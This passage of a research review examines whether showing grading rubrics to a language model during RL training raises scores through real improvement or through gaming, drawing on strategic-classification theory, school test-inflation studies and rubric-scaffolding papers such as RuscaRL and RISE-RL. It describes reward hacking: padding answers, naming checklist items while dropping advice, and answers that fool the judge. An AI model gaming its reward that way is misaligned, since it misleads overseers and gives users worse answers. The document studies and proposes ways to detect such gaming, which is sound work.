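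A more recent result also favors disclosure. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies repeated decisions in which people can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. Hiding the current rule can multiply the bound on the decision-maker's mistakes by $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ governs the weighting of past rules, or by ten when $\gamma = 0.9$. The bound covers the worst case, so there could be far fewer mistakes in an ordinary one.

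A decision-maker can also reveal part of the rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models applicants who begin with beliefs about which rule is in force and a decision-maker who may truthfully narrow the possibilities. In one example, two thirds of applicants are qualified. Passing adds 1 to an applicant's payoff, and an unqualified applicant can pose as qualified by giving up 0.75. If the decision-maker publishes the rule, posing yields a net gain of 0.25, so all the unqualified applicants do it and a third of the decisions are wrong. If the decision-maker says only that the rule is one of two, and applicants think both equally likely, posing works half the time. The expected gain from passing is then 0.5, which is less than the 0.75 given up.

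Complete secrecy would also have stopped the posing, but it can leave qualified people unprepared. Cohen and colleagues mention a technology firm that tells job candidates to expect questions about lists and binary trees. A competent programmer can review those topics in an evening, while someone who can't program would need the exact questions to have a chance. Releasing some information can therefore work better than releasing all or none of it, though finding the best amount is computationally hard in general.

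### Which of these results apply to a language model?

All of these models describe people who weigh rewards against effort, money or risk. GRPO has no term for effort.

The exploration bottleneck is worst for behavior that the policy rarely produces. Suppose that in 1 percent of its answers, the policy asks what the ear drops are. The chance that at least one of 16 rollouts asks is $1 - 0.99^{16}$, or about 15 percent. If the policy asks in 20 percent of its answers, the chance is 97 percent.

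Lazear's advice to announce requirements to struggling students carries over to policies if we treat rare behaviors as the equivalent of hard topics. Showing a criterion should then help most when the policy seldom meets it unprompted, which is the reasoning behind the scaffold of Zhou and colleagues. The analogy is imperfect because a student who finds a topic too hard never learns it, while a policy that happens to produce a rare behavior becomes a little more likely to repeat it. A policy trained with a hidden rubric might therefore learn difficult criteria late instead of never.

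His advice to keep standards vague for able students carries over less well. A hidden rubric gives the policy a reason to cover anything the rubric might contain, as a secret exam encourages students to study the whole syllabus. But students can study more without writing more, whereas a policy has to write a longer answer to cover more points. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, answers nearly tripled in length with the rubric hidden. In the 20-point example, a policy with no length limit would list all 20. A policy that could see the eight would have less reason to add the other 12, which is good for the reader in Case B and bad in Case A.

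Ederer and colleagues' argument mostly doesn't carry over to GRPO, because it depends on the worker disliking risk. GRPO raises the policy's average score and has no built-in preference for a safe score over a gamble with the same average. In their model, secrecy doesn't balance the efforts of a risk-neutral worker. The main drawback of secrecy also disappears, since nobody has to pay the policy extra for bearing risk. Dropping criteria at random, as Yang and colleagues do, resembles rewarding a random subset of tasks, but any benefit must come mainly from something other than risk aversion.

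A rubric can also encourage balance because more text about a yes-or-no criterion earns nothing once the answer meets it, so the policy gains only by covering something else. This works whether the rubric is hidden or visible, but a policy that sees the rubric balances its answer across the listed points and has no reason to include unlisted ones.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's result about swapping fits a policy best, because it requires only that training finds whatever scores highest in the available space. In the edited answers of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, merely naming a checklist item raised the score far more than deleting the most important advice lowered it. A policy with limited space therefore scores higher by replacing advice with mentions of checklist items, even if it can't see the rubric. Seeing the rubric would probably let it make the swap in less space, because it could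 mention only the items that count.

The encouraging half of their theorem carries over more weakly. If the easiest way to meet the criteria is to give a good answer, showing them to the policy should do little harm. But the proof that suitable weights exist doesn't extend neatly to yes-or-no criteria, where scores don't rise smoothly with effort. It also doesn't show that a particular rubric has the right weights or covers everything that matters. In Case A, no weighting of the eight listed points would give the policy a reason to write about the other 12.

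Research on strategic classification correctly assumes that a secret rule leaks, since a policy learns the recurring parts of a hidden rubric from its scores. The harm that Ghalme and colleagues describe is less of a concern in training. A rejected loan applicant may not get another chance, but a policy gets thousands, and its trainer can read its answers at any time to see what it has learned. Ghalme and colleagues also count mistaken decisions, while a trainer cares about the quality of the answers.

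Partial disclosure is a more promising idea to borrow. A trainer could tell the policy that an answer about ear pain should deal with the drops, without saying that it earns points for asking what the drops are. This would work if the hint helped a policy that can give sound advice more than one that was only collecting points. But a capable language model could guess the criterion from the hint, and the partial rubric would then reveal nearly as much as the full one.

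## What happened when schools told people what would be graded?

Researchers have studied the effects of telling people how their work will be graded in two settings, high-stakes tests and classroom rubrics. Studies of high-stakes tests, which can decide whether students move up a grade or teachers keep their jobs, compare the scores with an independent measure of learning. The students usually know the style of the test but not the questions. Studies of classroom rubrics compare students who read the criteria before an assignment with students who didn't, but their combined results don't show whether any gains come from better work or from closer attention to the criteria.

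### Checking one test with another

A test score can rise even if students have not learned more of the subject. They may have practiced that test's particular content and format, or they may simply try harder on the day. Education researchers call this score inflation. If $G$ is the gain in general skill, $S$ is the gain in skills that help only on this test, and $E$ is the gain from extra effort on the day, the high-stakes score rises by

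$$\Delta H = G + S + E$$

Researchers can't separate these three parts using the high-stakes scores alone. Scores on a second test of the same subject, with no consequences and no special preparation, should rise only by $G$, so the difference between the two gains estimates $S + E$. When researchers measure gaming by a policy, judges who haven't read the rubric serve the same purpose as the second test.

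Comparing gains is safer than comparing scores, because students may not try very hard on a test that doesn't count. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, argue that this lack of effort should be about the same every year, so it shouldn't affect gains. The two tests also need to cover similar skills, or their gains could differ without any score inflation.

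Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) made such a comparison in a large, poor urban district in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test (Test C) until 1986, then switched to a similar one (Test B). In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third graders in 36 schools. The table shows the median school's mathematics score in grade equivalents, where 4.3 is typical of a student three months into fourth grade.

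| Year | Test | Who gave it | Median school's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C | the district | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B | the district | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B | the district | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Test C | the researchers | 3.83 |

Official mathematics scores fell by half a school year when the test changed and had fully recovered by 1990. On the old test, scores in 1990 were still four months below their 1986 level. When Koretz and colleagues adjusted the old test to newer national norms, its 1990 median dropped to 3.7, six months below the official score. The 1986 score was probably inflated too, because it also came from a high-stakes test, so the students of 1990 didn't necessarily know less mathematics than those of 1986.

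The students might have done badly on the old test because they had no reason to try. To check this, Koretz and colleagues gave another group a new version of Test B, with different questions in the same format, a few weeks after the official one. The scores were within one month of the official ones, even though nothing depended on them. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the gap, though practice on the official test could have hidden some of its effect. The result also suggests that students hadn't just memorized the questions but had become good at the kind of question on Test B, much as a policy can learn the generic criteria that recur in hidden rubrics.

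A third group took a test with the same content as Test B but with some open-ended questions. Koretz and colleagues used results from two other districts to adjust for its difficulty. Students scored 15 percentile points lower on it than on the official test in mathematics, and seven points lower in reading. The evidence for reading was weaker overall, and students who took both Tests B and C in 1990 had nearly the same reading scores on each.

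*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this research, objects that nobody has identified the district or the tests, which does make the results hard for outsiders to check. Koretz and colleagues had promised the district confidentiality, and another district withdrew weeks before testing for fear of the political consequences of being recognized. Later studies of Texas and Chicago used named tests.

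### Texas and Chicago

Texas students had to pass the state's test to graduate from high school, and the results affected teachers' evaluations. The state published the questions after each round, and the next year's questions were similar. Scores rose so quickly that people called the gains the "Texas miracle."

Klein and colleagues compared these gains with gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that samples schools across the country and has no consequences for them. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on the national test, about the same as in the country as a whole. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas improved much more than the rest of the country on the national test, but its gains on the state test were even larger.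 Klein and colleagues think narrow test preparation is a plausible explanation, though they say they don't know the cause.

Klein and colleagues gave about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools three tests besides the state test. Schools that did well on one of the three usually did well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. The correlations between these tests and the state test were only −0.07 to 0.21, so a school's average on the state test barely predicted its average on the other three. The schools were not a representative sample, and the researchers are reluctant to generalize from them.

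An earlier report from RAND, the research organization where Klein and colleagues worked, had praised Texas's results on the national test. That report compared Texas with other states after adjusting for students' backgrounds, whereas Klein and colleagues asked whether the gains on the state test also appeared on the national one. Texas schools could have been better than most and still have had inflated scores on the state test. The two reports are therefore compatible, although Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* presents them as in direct conflict.

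*Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) examines Chicago's test score gains question by question. Starting in the 1996–97 school year, third, sixth and eighth graders had to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to move up a grade. Schools went on probation if fewer than 15 percent of their students met the national norm in reading. Compared with other Midwestern cities, Chicago's scores rose by about 0.35 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.25 in reading.

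Chicago students also took an Illinois state test that didn't count towards promotion or probation. Their scores on it had been catching up with those of other Illinois cities since before the policy, and they made no comparable jump afterwards, except to some extent in eighth grade. The Illinois test put less emphasis on plain computation, so the difference in content may explain part of the gap between the results on the two tests.

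The city used the same set of Iowa questions in 1994, 1996 and 1998, so Jacob could see which questions students had answered better over time. The table compares 1998 with the two earlier years.

| Questions on the Iowa test | Rise in share answered correctly (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Mathematics: computation and number concepts | 3.9 |
| Mathematics: estimation, data and word problems | 1.7 |
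| Reading: first fifth of the test | 3.6 |
| Reading: last fifth of the test | 6.7 |

In mathematics, students improved most on basic skills, which are easier to teach and more common on the Iowa test than on the Illinois one. In reading, they improved about equally on every type of question but most on questions at the end of the test, which suggests they were trying harder for longer. The mathematics pattern points to $S$ in the equation above, and the reading pattern points to $E$.

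Schools also put less effort into subjects that didn't count. Gains in mathematics and reading were two to four times larger than gains in science and social studies. But scores in science and social studies and on the Illinois test also rose, so Jacob suggests that students may not have lost much in other skills.

Schools in all three places faced both strong pressure and a predictable test. None of the studies compared schools that could predict the questions with schools that couldn't. The studies are good evidence that scores can become inflated under pressure even when nobody sees the questions in advance, but they don't show how much more inflated scores would be if people did see them.

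### Giving students the rubric before they write

Studies of classroom rubrics come closer to testing disclosure. Typically, one group of students gets the criteria before starting an assignment, and a control group doesn't.

Some education researchers distrust the practice. Mabry (1999), in *Writing to the Rubric*, criticized test-driven school reform and the standardized scoring of student writing. Torrance (2007) and Sadler (2014) objected to sharing criteria with students at all. According to Panadero, Jonsson and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Rubrics on Academic Performance, Self-Regulated Learning, and self-Efficacy*, Torrance and Sadler claim that sharing criteria almost inevitably leads to "criteria compliance," where students work to satisfy the list. Panadero and colleagues add that an earlier review by two of their own team found little evidence for this beyond anecdotes and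 personal experience.

Panadero and colleagues combined 54 comparisons from 21 studies of rubrics and academic performance. They expressed each result as an effect size, the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. Because studies with positive results are more likely to be published, the researchers also estimated what the effect would be if this bias were moderate or severe.

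| Estimate | Effect size |
|---|---|
| All 54 comparisons, uncorrected | 0.57 |
| Corrected for moderate publication bias | 0.45 |
| Corrected for severe publication bias | 0.33 |
| Improvement from before to after, 12 studies | 0.38 |

Panadero and colleagues consider an effect size of 0.45 most likely, which would put the average student with a rubric ahead of about two thirds of students without one. But the results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a clear harm (−0.56) to a very large benefit (1.70).

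We can't tell whether any of this gain is gaming without knowing whether graders scored the work with the same rubric the students had read. Panadero and colleagues tested eleven possible reasons the results differed between studies, including the students' ages and the number of criteria, but not whether the rubrics were the same. They do mention that researchers use rubrics to judge whether students have improved, which may make the effect look larger.

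If a rubric for a persuasive essay asks for reasons against the writer's claim, a student who reads it might think harder about the other side, or might just add a paragraph that begins "Some people disagree." A grader using the same rubric could give both essays the point. Readers who hadn't seen the rubric might tell them apart, just as a second test did for the district's mathematics scores. So the average effect shows that rubrics help students score higher, but not how much of the gain such readers would notice.

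The studies also tested more than the rubric. All of them had students use it to assess their own or each other's work, and most added other teaching aids, such as feedback or model assignments. In the most successful studies, according to *Using rubrics for formative purposes* (Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues, 2025), teachers explained the rubric and how to use it. Students produced a piece of work, received feedback or assessed it themselves, and then revised it. Handing out the criteria alone might do much less.

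If sharing criteria made students merely compliant, they might also become worse at planning and checking their own work. In the five studies that measured these skills, the effect was small and positive (0.23, with an uncertainty range of −0.15 to 0.60). This estimate shows no sign of harm but is too imprecise to rule it out.

### How far the comparison with a trained model goes

A test covers only part of a subject, just as a rubric covers only part of what makes a good answer, and in both cases pressure to score well raises the measured part most. In Chicago, the schools most at risk of probation gained the most. In sixth-grade mathematics, students in the weakest schools gained 0.16 standard deviations more than comparable students in the strongest. Scores also rose more where points were easier to earn. Chicago students improved more on computation than on word problems, and Mahmoud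 and colleagues' medical model improved more on safety disclaimers than on specific facts.

But the effects on everything else differed. Chicago's science scores still rose, while the medical policy's answers became less accurate and much less concise. One reason may be that padding makes the policy's whole answer worse, while practicing fractions doesn't make a student worse at science.

A Chicago student also had far fewer graded attempts than the medical policy, which had about a million scored answers. Students took the Iowa test once a year, with one retake after summer school for those who failed. That left them little chance to discover by trial and error which weak answers a grader would accept.

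A school district may be a better analogy than a student for the model being trained, because a district sees thousands of results and can adjust its teaching. In the district that Koretz and colleagues studied, mathematics scores on the new test rose most between the test's first and second years. Chicago's gains also grew from 1997 to 2000, though later students had also spent longer under the accountability policy. But a district gets only one main round of feedback a year.

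Students can also learn the reason for a criterion. If a teacher explains why an essay should consider objections, a student may consider them even when no rubric requires it. A language model may be able to explain the reason too, but GRPO updates the model using only the score. People can also game a score by changing which results count, whereas a policy can't choose which prompts count towards its reward. As the share of Chicago students in special education rose from 11.6 to 13.9 percent, more low scorers were in programs whose results often didn't count.

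Classroom rubrics also differ from training rubrics. Panadero and colleagues define a rubric as a list of criteria with descriptions of several levels of quality for each, as distinct from a checklist. Most training rubrics are closer to checklists. A classroom rubric might describe what separates a weak counterargument from a convincing one, while a training criterion such as "mentions swimmer's ear" specifies only what to include. The benefits found in classrooms may depend partly on those descriptions of quality.

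## What happens when the rubric is in the training prompt?

Training with a visible rubric can produce a better or worse policy than training with a hidden one, depending on how long the criteria stay in the prompt and how the algorithm learns from the answers. In both papers that kept the criteria in the prompt until the end of training, the policy scored lower on HealthBench than one trained with a hidden rubric. One method that removes the criteria early scored higher than a hidden rubric in the paper that introduced it, but lower in the other paper's re-run, where a newer early-removal method scored highest. Neither paper measured gaming, so most of the evidence is about how well the policy scores.

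### Why a trainer would show the rubric

The main reason is the exploration bottleneck. A reward can't reinforce behavior that no rollout shows, and putting a criterion in the prompt makes the behavior more common. Raising the criterion's weight can't introduce behavior that is missing from the sampled answers, as *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out. If all eight answers to the ear-pain message fail to ask what the drops are, making the question worth 40 points instead of 4 would change nothing.

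Many rubric criteria are rarely met. In *RISE-RL*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an untrained 4-billion-parameter model write eight answers to each of 16 health questions. The model met 230 of the 391 rubric criteria in at most two of the eight answers.

Training can also make rare behavior rarer. Zhou and colleagues tracked the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its word choices are, and found that it fell throughout training when the rubric was hidden. A policy that writes nearly the same answer every time is less likely to produce something new.

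The bottleneck seems to slow learning more than stop it. On the 16 health questions, Hou and colleagues tracked the criteria that the untrained model had rarely met. When the rubric was hidden during training, the share of these criteria that the policy met rose from 16 percent at step 100 to 26 percent at step 300. For a policy that had seen some criteria early in training, the share rose from 16 to 33 percent.

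### How the scaffold works

Zhou and colleagues call their scaffolding method RuscaRL. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and the share of the rubric that it sees for each one depends on the answer's place in the group and on how much of the training is complete:

$$\text{share for answer } i = \frac{8-i}{7} \times \frac{1}{1+e^{125(t-0.2)}}$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. The second factor stays close to 1 at first, passes one half at $t = 0.2$, and then drops to almost nothing. For a rubric of 11 criteria, about the HealthBench average, the eight answers get these numbers of criteria:

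| Stage of training | Criteria shown to answers 1 to 8 |
|---|---|
| First 15% | 11, 9, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2, 0 |
| At 20% | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 |
| After 25% | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Zhou and colleagues describe the withdrawal of the criteria from the prompt as gradual, but with these settings it takes less than a tenth of training. They train for five passes over the data, so the prompt includes criteria during roughly the first pass and the rubric is hidden for the other four.

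The prompt lists points to include and avoid, without their weights. It also tells the policy not to mention the criteria, and warns that "revealing that you have access to evaluation criteria would be considered cheating." A policy in these runs may therefore still be using the rubric even if it never mentions it. The judge scores every answer against the complete rubric, however much of it the policy saw.

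### Four ways to combine writing and updating

Even if the policy wrote an answer with criteria in its prompt, the trainer can leave them out when GRPO updates the policy. There are four possible combinations:

- **Write without the rubric, update without it.** This is ordinary hidden-rubric training.
- **Write with it, update with it.** The policy learns to write good answers when its prompt contains a rubric, and has to carry the skill over to prompts that don't.
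- **Write with it, update without it.** The policy learns to produce, from the question alone, answers that it first wrote with help. RuscaRL does this.
- **Write without it, update with it.** The policy would practice responding to rubrics using answers that never benefited from one. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues tested this, and it has no obvious use.

Zhou and colleagues compared the first three on HealthBench-500, a random 500 of the benchmark's conversations, after training on the other 4,500. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same small model that Mahmoud and colleagues used. Zhou and colleagues also tried leaving the full rubric in the prompt throughout training. They adapted this idea from MeRF, an earlier method that describes the scoring rules to the model in its prompt. The 36.8 in the table comes from their adaptation, so it is weak evidence about MeRF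 in its original form.

| Rubric while writing | Rubric while updating | HealthBench-500 | LLMEval-Med | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 23.4 | 48.0 | 61.8 |
| None | no | 52.0 | 56.5 | 62.3 |
| Full rubric throughout | yes | 36.8 | 56.1 | 57.9 |
| Withdrawn early | yes | 45.7 | 55.7 | 62.8 |
| Withdrawn early (RuscaRL) | no | 56.4 | 65.3 | 63.5 |

LLMEval-Med has a model judge answers to clinical questions against experts' reference answers and checklists. MedQA is a multiple-choice medical exam.

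The last two rows differ only in whether the update includes the criteria. The two procedures are nearly the same once the scaffold is removed, so unless the 10.7-point gap on HealthBench is a chance difference between runs, it must come mostly from the first fifth of training. That would mean a short period with a visible rubric can affect the policy long afterwards. These scores don't measure whether gaming also lasts.

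RuscaRL's choice is mathematically improper. GRPO multiplies each update by the word's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. Suppose the policy begins a question about the drops with probability 0.5 when it can see the criterion and 0.02 when it can't. The proper ratio for training a policy that won't see the rubric is 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04, which makes the update very small because the policy would rarely have written those words without the rubric. RuscaRL leaves the rubric out of both probabilities, so the ratio starts at 1 and the update keeps its full size. Zhou and colleagues also tried the proper ratio and scored 44.8 on HealthBench-500, which they attribute to noisier updates.

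Huang and colleagues use a more careful correction. When the policy is weak at a particular skill, it writes half of its answers with guidance and half without. They weight each answer by its probability without guidance, divided by the average of its probabilities with and without guidance. This weight cannot exceed 2, which keeps the updates stable. But an answer that is 25 times as likely with guidance gets a weight of only about 0.08, so this method also learns slowly from the most unfamiliar answers.

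### Does the scaffold beat a hidden rubric?

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, putting the rubric in the training prompt made a 4.4-point difference on HealthBench-500. Keeping this scaffolding constant throughout training did much worse than withdrawing it, and withdrawing it more slowly also did worse. They think the policy comes to depend on the criteria and responds less to the question.

The low score of 36.8 for the always-visible rubric needs careful interpretation because Zhou and colleagues don't specify whether the test prompts contained a rubric. The prompts probably didn't, since the untrained model scored 23.4, close to the 21.4 that Mahmoud and colleagues measured for the same model without a rubric. If so, the 36.8 measures how well the policy answers without the rubric it always had in training, not how well it would answer with it.

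The always-visible rubric did better than the hidden one on MedQA when Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with the base version of the model, which has had no training in following instructions. The always-visible rubric raised the model's MedQA score from 55.3 to 60.3, while the hidden rubric lowered it to 48.2. On HealthBench-500, the model still scored lower with the always-visible rubric, at 21.7 compared with 42.0 with the hidden one.

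Stronger models gained more from the scaffold. Its advantage over a hidden rubric was 4.4 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 6.9 for a newer 4-billion-parameter one that started at 40.2, and 7.8 for a 30-billion-parameter one that started at 46.9. Zhou and colleagues suggest that scaffolding works best for models that already follow instructions well. A model must be able to act on a criterion to benefit from reading it. These results run against Lazear's advice to announce requirements to struggling students, which suggests that weaker policies should benefit most from seeing the criteria.

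The policy may not need to see the rubric to get much of this benefit. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1, a stronger model, write answers with the criteria in view, and trained the small model to imitate them. Training that model further with the rubric hidden brought it to 55.5, close to the scaffold's 56.4. The base version, however, scored lower with the imitation stage (36.5) than without it (42.0). Other methods let a teacher read the rubric throughout training.

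They also chose the withdrawal schedule by comparing results on HealthBench, the benchmark in the main comparison, which may flatter the scaffold slightly.

#### When half the rubric is missing

In one robustness test, Zhou and colleagues randomly deleted half of the criteria from each training rubric, trained new policies, and tested them on the same benchmarks. The test doesn't measure gaming directly, but it resembles Case A, in which the rubric lists only some of the points that matter. If showing the criteria teaches a policy to cover the list and ignore everything else, the scaffolded policy's scores should drop more than the hidden-rubric policy's.

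| Training rubric | HealthBench-500, hidden | HealthBench-500, scaffold | LLMEval-Med, hidden | LLMEval-Med, scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 52.0 | 56.4 | 56.5 | 65.3 |
| Half deleted | 43.2 | 48.1 | 54.8 | 58.6 |
| Points lost | 8.8 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 6.7 |

The two policies lost about the same on HealthBench, but the scaffolded policy lost four times as much on LLMEval-Med, though it still finished ahead. These results give some support to the worry about omissions, but no sign that the scaffold made the policy worse overall than a hidden rubric did. The test is mild because the policy saw criteria for only a fifth of training, and because many HealthBench criteria recur across conversations, so a policy could learn a deleted criterion from another prompt that kept it.

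### The re-run that found a collapse

Hou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 14 billion parameters on writing, chat, health and science prompts from RubricHub, with a separate policy for each domain. They compared hidden-rubric training, their own version of RuscaRL, and their new method, RISE-RL. They tested every policy without a rubric in the prompt.

| Training | Average of 8 benchmarks, 4B | Average of 8 benchmarks, 14B | Creative writing, 14B | Arena-Hard, 14B |
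|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.24 | 57.12 | 64.94 | 21.09 |
| Hidden rubric | 56.19 | 67.19 | 64.93 | 49.94 |
| RuscaRL | 48.16 | 58.90 | 42.78 | 45.96 |
| RISE-RL | 57.49 | 70.52 | 70.96 | 57.97 |

RuscaRL barely improved on the untrained models overall, and it made the larger model much worse at creative writing.

In the training curves for two RuscaRL runs, one on writing and one on chat, the reward fell abruptly when the rubric scaffold disappeared after about 100 of the 500 steps. It then partly recovered but stayed below its early level until the end of training.

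Some of that fall is unavoidable. Until step 100, the reward comes mostly from answers that the policy wrote with the criteria in view, which raises their scores. The reward would therefore drop when the criteria were removed, even if the policy had learned a lot. The final scores are better evidence of damage.

Hou and colleagues suggest that RuscaRL's grouping caused the problem. Suppose the policy usually scores 0.3 without help, but this time it writes an unaided answer that scores 0.4. The other answers in the group had criteria to work from, so the group averages 0.6, and GRPO makes the 0.4 answer less likely. Training during the scaffolded stage can therefore push the policy away from its best unaided answers. In their tests of RISE-RL, putting guided and unguided answers in one group did worse than keeping them apart on all four benchmarks.

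The two papers share several benchmarks, and on HealthBench the re-run and the original disagree about the scaffold:

| Experiment | Policy | Untrained | Hidden rubric | RuscaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3, 4B | 40.2 | 49.6 | 56.5 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3, 30B | 46.9 | 53.3 | 61.1 |
| Hou and colleagues | Qwen3, 4B | 37.4 | 52.0 | 43.5 |
| Hou and colleagues | Qwen3, 14B | 43.9 | 57.9 | 50.9 |

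The two small models have similar results with a hidden rubric, but the scaffold added 7 points for one and subtracted 8 for the other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found almost no difference between the scaffold and a hidden rubric in a third comparison.

Several differences could explain this. Zhou and colleagues trained on HealthBench's own rubrics and tested on other HealthBench conversations. Hou and colleagues trained on RubricHub, whose rubrics were probably about twice as long, and a long rubric may distract the policy from the user's request. Hou and colleagues also penalized overlong answers in their hidden-rubric and RISE-RL runs, but list no such penalty for RuscaRL. They removed RuscaRL's scaffold at 20 percent of training for both models, but chose the removal time for RISE-RL separately for each model and domain. Zhou and colleagues adjusted RuscaRL's removal time and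 used 10 percent for their largest Qwen3 model.

The re-run also isn't independent. Both papers have authors at Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, and members of both teams helped build RubricHub. That overlap may have helped the re-run reproduce the original method faithfully, but each team was also comparing its own new method with an older one, and each found that its own did better.

### How RISE-RL filters guided answers

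RISE-RL shows the policy a few criteria that it keeps missing, and learns only from the resulting answers that score well. In the early part of training, it handles each prompt as follows:

1. The policy writes eight answers without any criteria, and GRPO learns from them in the usual way.
2. For each criterion, the algorithm multiplies its weight by the number of answers that missed it, and picks the five highest results.
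3. The policy writes eight more answers with those five criteria added to the prompt.
4. The judge scores the new answers against the complete rubric. The algorithm discards any that don't beat the average of the first eight.
5. The algorithm trains the policy to produce the remaining answers from the original prompt, without the criteria.

Suppose a rubric gives 6 points for explaining the causes of ear pain, which two of eight answers miss, and 4 points for asking what the drops are, which all eight miss. Their priorities are 6 × 2 = 12 and 4 × 8 = 32, so the criterion about the drops is more urgent to show.

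In step 5, the algorithm gives answers more weight the further they beat the average. It also concentrates on words that the policy would be unlikely to write by itself. If $p$ is a word's probability under the original prompt, the strength of its update is proportional to

$$\frac{0.1}{p + 0.1}$$

A word with $p = 0.02$ gets a factor of 0.83, and one with $p = 0.9$ gets 0.10 because the policy is already likely to write it. Hou and colleagues add this training signal to GRPO with a small weight. The guided answers are left out of the group average, so they can't make a good unaided answer look bad by comparison.

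Filtering out bad guided answers appears to help. When Hou and colleagues instead kept every guided answer and trained the policy away from the bad ones, the average of two science benchmarks fell from 63.10 to 60.44. Withdrawing the guidance also matters. In the health domain, the larger model scored 57.92 on HealthBench with a hidden rubric, 59.44 with guidance withdrawn after 60 steps, and 55.96 with guidance throughout. The gap was smaller on the average of three health benchmarks, where the scores were 70.85, 73.11 and 71.06, and guidance throughout did about as well as a hidden rubric.

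The gains over hidden-rubric training are modest. For the smaller model, the average advantage was 1.3 points. On HealthBench it was 0.3, about as much as a single policy's scores varied between repeated tests. RISE-RL also needs extra answers and extra judging, and when Hou and colleagues gave the hidden-rubric policy about the same training time on writing, the advantage shrank from 2.3 points to 1.2. They tested each policy three times but don't report repeating the training, so small differences could be due to chance.

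The filter can remove an answer that covers the five displayed criteria but neglects the rest of the rubric. It can't detect an answer that neglects something the rubric omits, because it uses the same rubric and judge as the reward. An answer that fools the judge is more likely to pass the filter, and if the trick is unfamiliar to the policy, its words get the strongest updates.

### What the scores leave out

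HealthBench scores also come from a rubric, so they can't distinguish better answers from gaming here. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues report how long the answers became, though length was the clearest sign of gaming in the hidden-rubric experiments.

The multiple-choice exams are more useful, because a policy can't earn marks on them by padding. In its original test, RuscaRL gained 1.7 points on MedQA and 33.0 on HealthBench-500. RISE-RL raised the larger model's MedQA score from 73.5 to 81.6, while training with a hidden rubric reached 78.2. These results suggest that early guidance needn't make a policy less knowledgeable, but the exams don't measure whether its long answers are readable or well judged.

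Arena-Hard, which Hou and colleagues ran with a control for style, is the closest thing to a rubric-free judgement. RISE-RL's larger model won 58.0 percent of its comparisons, compared with 49.9 percent for a hidden rubric and 46.0 percent for RuscaRL. This is some evidence that visible criteria can produce real improvements in chat. But Wang and colleagues' self-praising policy also gained slightly on Arena-Hard, so a higher win rate doesn't rule out gaming.

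Some published examples show how hard it is to tell better answers from answers that merely satisfy the rubric. Zhou and colleagues present one, in which a user feels nauseous and vomits after eating, to show that their policy gives better answers. The untrained model scores 0.29, and the RuscaRL policy scores 1.00 with an answer that asks for more information and lists ten signs that call for a trip to the emergency room. That answer is more thorough but also noticeably longer, and the rubric provides its only score.

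Hou and colleagues use a question from a woman nearly 36 weeks pregnant who wants to drive to Lake Tahoe. One criterion asks the answer to state that its information doesn't replace medical advice and to recommend consulting an obstetric provider before traveling. All eight of the untrained model's answers failed this criterion. After 300 training steps, five of eight answers from the hidden-rubric policy still failed, and none from the RISE-RL policy did. Exploration worked as intended here, but Mahmoud and colleagues' hidden-rubric policy also improved most on this kind of criterion, and a disclaimer is easy to add whether or not the rest of the advice is good.

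A clearer case comes from a creative-writing prompt that asks for a scene from a gladiator's day and forbids combat. The stories from the hidden-rubric policy and RISE-RL both include a fight and end with notes explaining how the story meets the brief. RISE-RL's notes are longer and list the smells, sounds, emotions and political themes the prompt asked for. The judge gave RISE-RL's story the highest score of the four for following instructions, 17.17 compared with 14.17 for the untrained model's. Hou and colleagues acknowledge both faults. The example doesn't show that seeing the criteria caused these mistakes, since the hidden-rubric policy made them too, but early guidance and its filter didn't prevent them.

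## Do models cheat more when they can see how they are graded?

Coding agents cheat much less when they can't see the tests that grade them, but they also solve fewer problems honestly. It is unclear whether the same holds for rubrics, because nobody seems to have tested this directly. Zhou et al. and Hou et al. trained policies with and without the rubric in the prompt, but measured only the policies' scores. Mahmoud et al. measured gaming in detail, but always hid the rubric during training.

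### The experiment nobody has run

A direct test would train the same model twice, with the same prompts, rubrics, judge and limit on answer length. The only difference would be that one policy has the rubric in its prompt. To catch gaming that exploits the rubric's omissions, the researchers could split each rubric at random, use half of the criteria for the reward and keep the other half for evaluation. With 20 criteria per rubric, one policy would read the ten that earn reward, and neither would read the other ten. The results, with invented numbers, might look like this:

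| Policy | Rewarded criteria met | Held-back criteria met | Total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden rubric | 50% | 40% | 9 |
| Visible rubric, better answers | 70% | 50% | 12 |
| Visible rubric, gaming | 70% | 20% | 9 |

A trainer who watched only the reward would see the same 20-point gain in the last two rows. The split is random, so the held-back criteria matter as much on average as the rewarded ones. The policy in the last row has therefore raised its score without helping the reader.

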